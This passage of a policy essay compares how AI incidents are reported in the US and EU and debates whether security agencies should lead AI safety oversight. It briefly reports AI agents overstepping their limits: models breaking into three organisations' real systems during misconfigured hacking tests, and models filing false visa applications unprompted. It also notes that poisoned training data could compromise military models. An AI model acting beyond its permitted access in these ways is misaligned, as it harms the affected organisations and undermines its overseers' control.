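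The gap is smaller in Europe. Twenty false applications might not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, but the AI Office can still demand documents, test the model, and order changes if it finds a serious risk. Those powers are strongest for the largest models. Article 55 might not apply to a smaller model that did the same thing.

Other incidents could fall under more than one authority. Between April and July 2026, Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests because the test environments were set up wrongly. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classifies this as a malfunction, but any of the three organisations could just as reasonably report it as an intrusion. If Anthropic reports an accident to one office and the organisations report an attack to another, neither office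 may realise that the reports describe the same event.

One way around the problem is to write rules that don't depend on the cause. Rescorla describes the best current practice for AI agents as assuming that the model will misbehave, with or without an attacker, and limiting the damage it can do. A rule barring test models from sending anything to outside websites would have stopped the visa applications, whoever or whatever caused them.

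### Does a national-security approach weaken safety?

The American bodies with the most influence over frontier models now come mainly from intelligence, defence and trade control. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this national-security approach lowers safety standards and eventually damages security too. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

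Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped to found modern risk analysis, thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people and a design target 10,000 times stricter. In a country of 340 million, that means at most 34,000 deaths a year and a target of about three. Because these limits are explicit, people can see them and argue about whether they are right.

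Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies have set the limits for AI themselves, and that they justify loose limits by the need to stay ahead of China. General tests of ability then replace evidence that a system works in a particular job, so a model might help choose military targets because of its scores on puzzles.

Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because companies hide how they build their models and armed forces hide how they use them. Commercial models also bring new weaknesses into military systems, since an attacker who tampers with a model's public training data may also affect the version a commander relies on. A country that skipped safety work to get ahead could therefore end up with weapons that are easier to sabotage.

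Events since they wrote in April 2025 support part of this. The test that decides which American models deserve attention is classified, and the review framework is unpublished, so the public can't tell what level of risk officials accept. But their dismissal of autonomous AI as speculative is now harder to defend, because models have since broken into real organisations and filed false visa applications without anyone asking them to.

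Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is also stronger against arms-race thinking than against security agencies themselves. They cite a US military safety standard as a model of good practice, and an army that applied it strictly to AI would have higher standards than most software companies.

### The case for giving security bodies the lead

Supporters of having a security agency lead can point to knowledge that other agencies lack. An intelligence service knows which foreign governments are trying to steal AI models and how good they are at it. The NSA employs professional hackers, so it can judge better than a product-safety office whether a model's hacking skills are dangerous. Some of its test questions also have to stay secret, because a public list of the most damaging attacks would help attackers.

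Security bodies can also act quickly. The Commerce Department restricted two models within days of their release, while the EU's rules for AI in medical devices will apply only four years after the AI Act entered into force. But acting quickly can disrupt legitimate use. The June restrictions led Anthropic to cut off every customer, including any who were using the models to repair their own software.

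A more serious problem is that an intelligence agency may want to exploit the weaknesses it finds. The NSA developed a way into Microsoft Windows and kept it secret for years. Somebody stole it, and in 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. An agency that tests AI models for hacking ability could also be tempted to keep the new flaws they find secret and exploit them.

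Governments could reduce these problems by giving security bodies the tests that depend on secrets and letting a body that answers to the public decide how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulation works roughly like this. The regulator keeps the details of a power station's design basis threat secret but publishes its goals for how much risk the station may add to the lives of people nearby.
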